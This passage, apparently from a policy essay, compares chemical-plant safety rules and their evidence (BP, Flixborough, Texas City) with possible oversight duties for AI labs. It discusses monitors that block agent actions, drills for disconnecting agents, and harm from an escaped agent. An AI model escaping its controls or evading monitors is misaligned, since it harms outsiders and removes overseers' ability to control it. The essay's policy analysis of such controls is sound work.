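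Audit findings are also plentiful, but only some are useful. Reporting the percentage of forms completed repeats the fault that the Baker Panel found in BP's audits. Better figures would be the share of sampled permissions that nobody had reviewed, the number of safety recommendations more than 90 days overdue, and the time it took to disconnect every agent in the last drill. Any of these could have revealed something like BP's 13-year delay.

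The number of actions that monitors block is a poor measure, although it is the easiest to collect. A rise could mean that agents attempted more dangerous actions, that there were more agents, or that the monitor improved.

### Two readings of the record

Supporters of site rules can point to a low accident rate in Europe, a falling rate in the United States, and investigations that trace disasters to failures to take steps the rules require. Flixborough involved an unreviewed change, and Texas City involved a missing study and ignored near misses. On this view, regulators should copy the duties for AI labs and enforce them better than OSHA did.

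Sceptics can reply that investigators find skipped steps at plants that exploded, but nobody knows how many other plants skipped the same steps and had no accident. Companies also have their own reasons to avoid explosions, which destroy expensive equipment, and engineers have improved valves, sensors and automatic shutdown systems over the same decades. By the mid-2000s, the limited data did not appear to show the large decreases in accidents that people had predicted when the rules of the 1990s began.

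The sceptics are right that nobody has established the size of the rules' effect on accidents. But if chemical plants became safer because of good equipment standards, experienced engineers and the high cost of accidents to their owners, as the sceptics suggest, AI labs can't count on the same improvement. They have few settled standards, and much of the damage from an escaped agent would fall on outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face. Because AI lacks those pressures, copying the chemical rules might achieve less than supporters hope, but relying on the pressures alone would be riskier than it was in chemicals.
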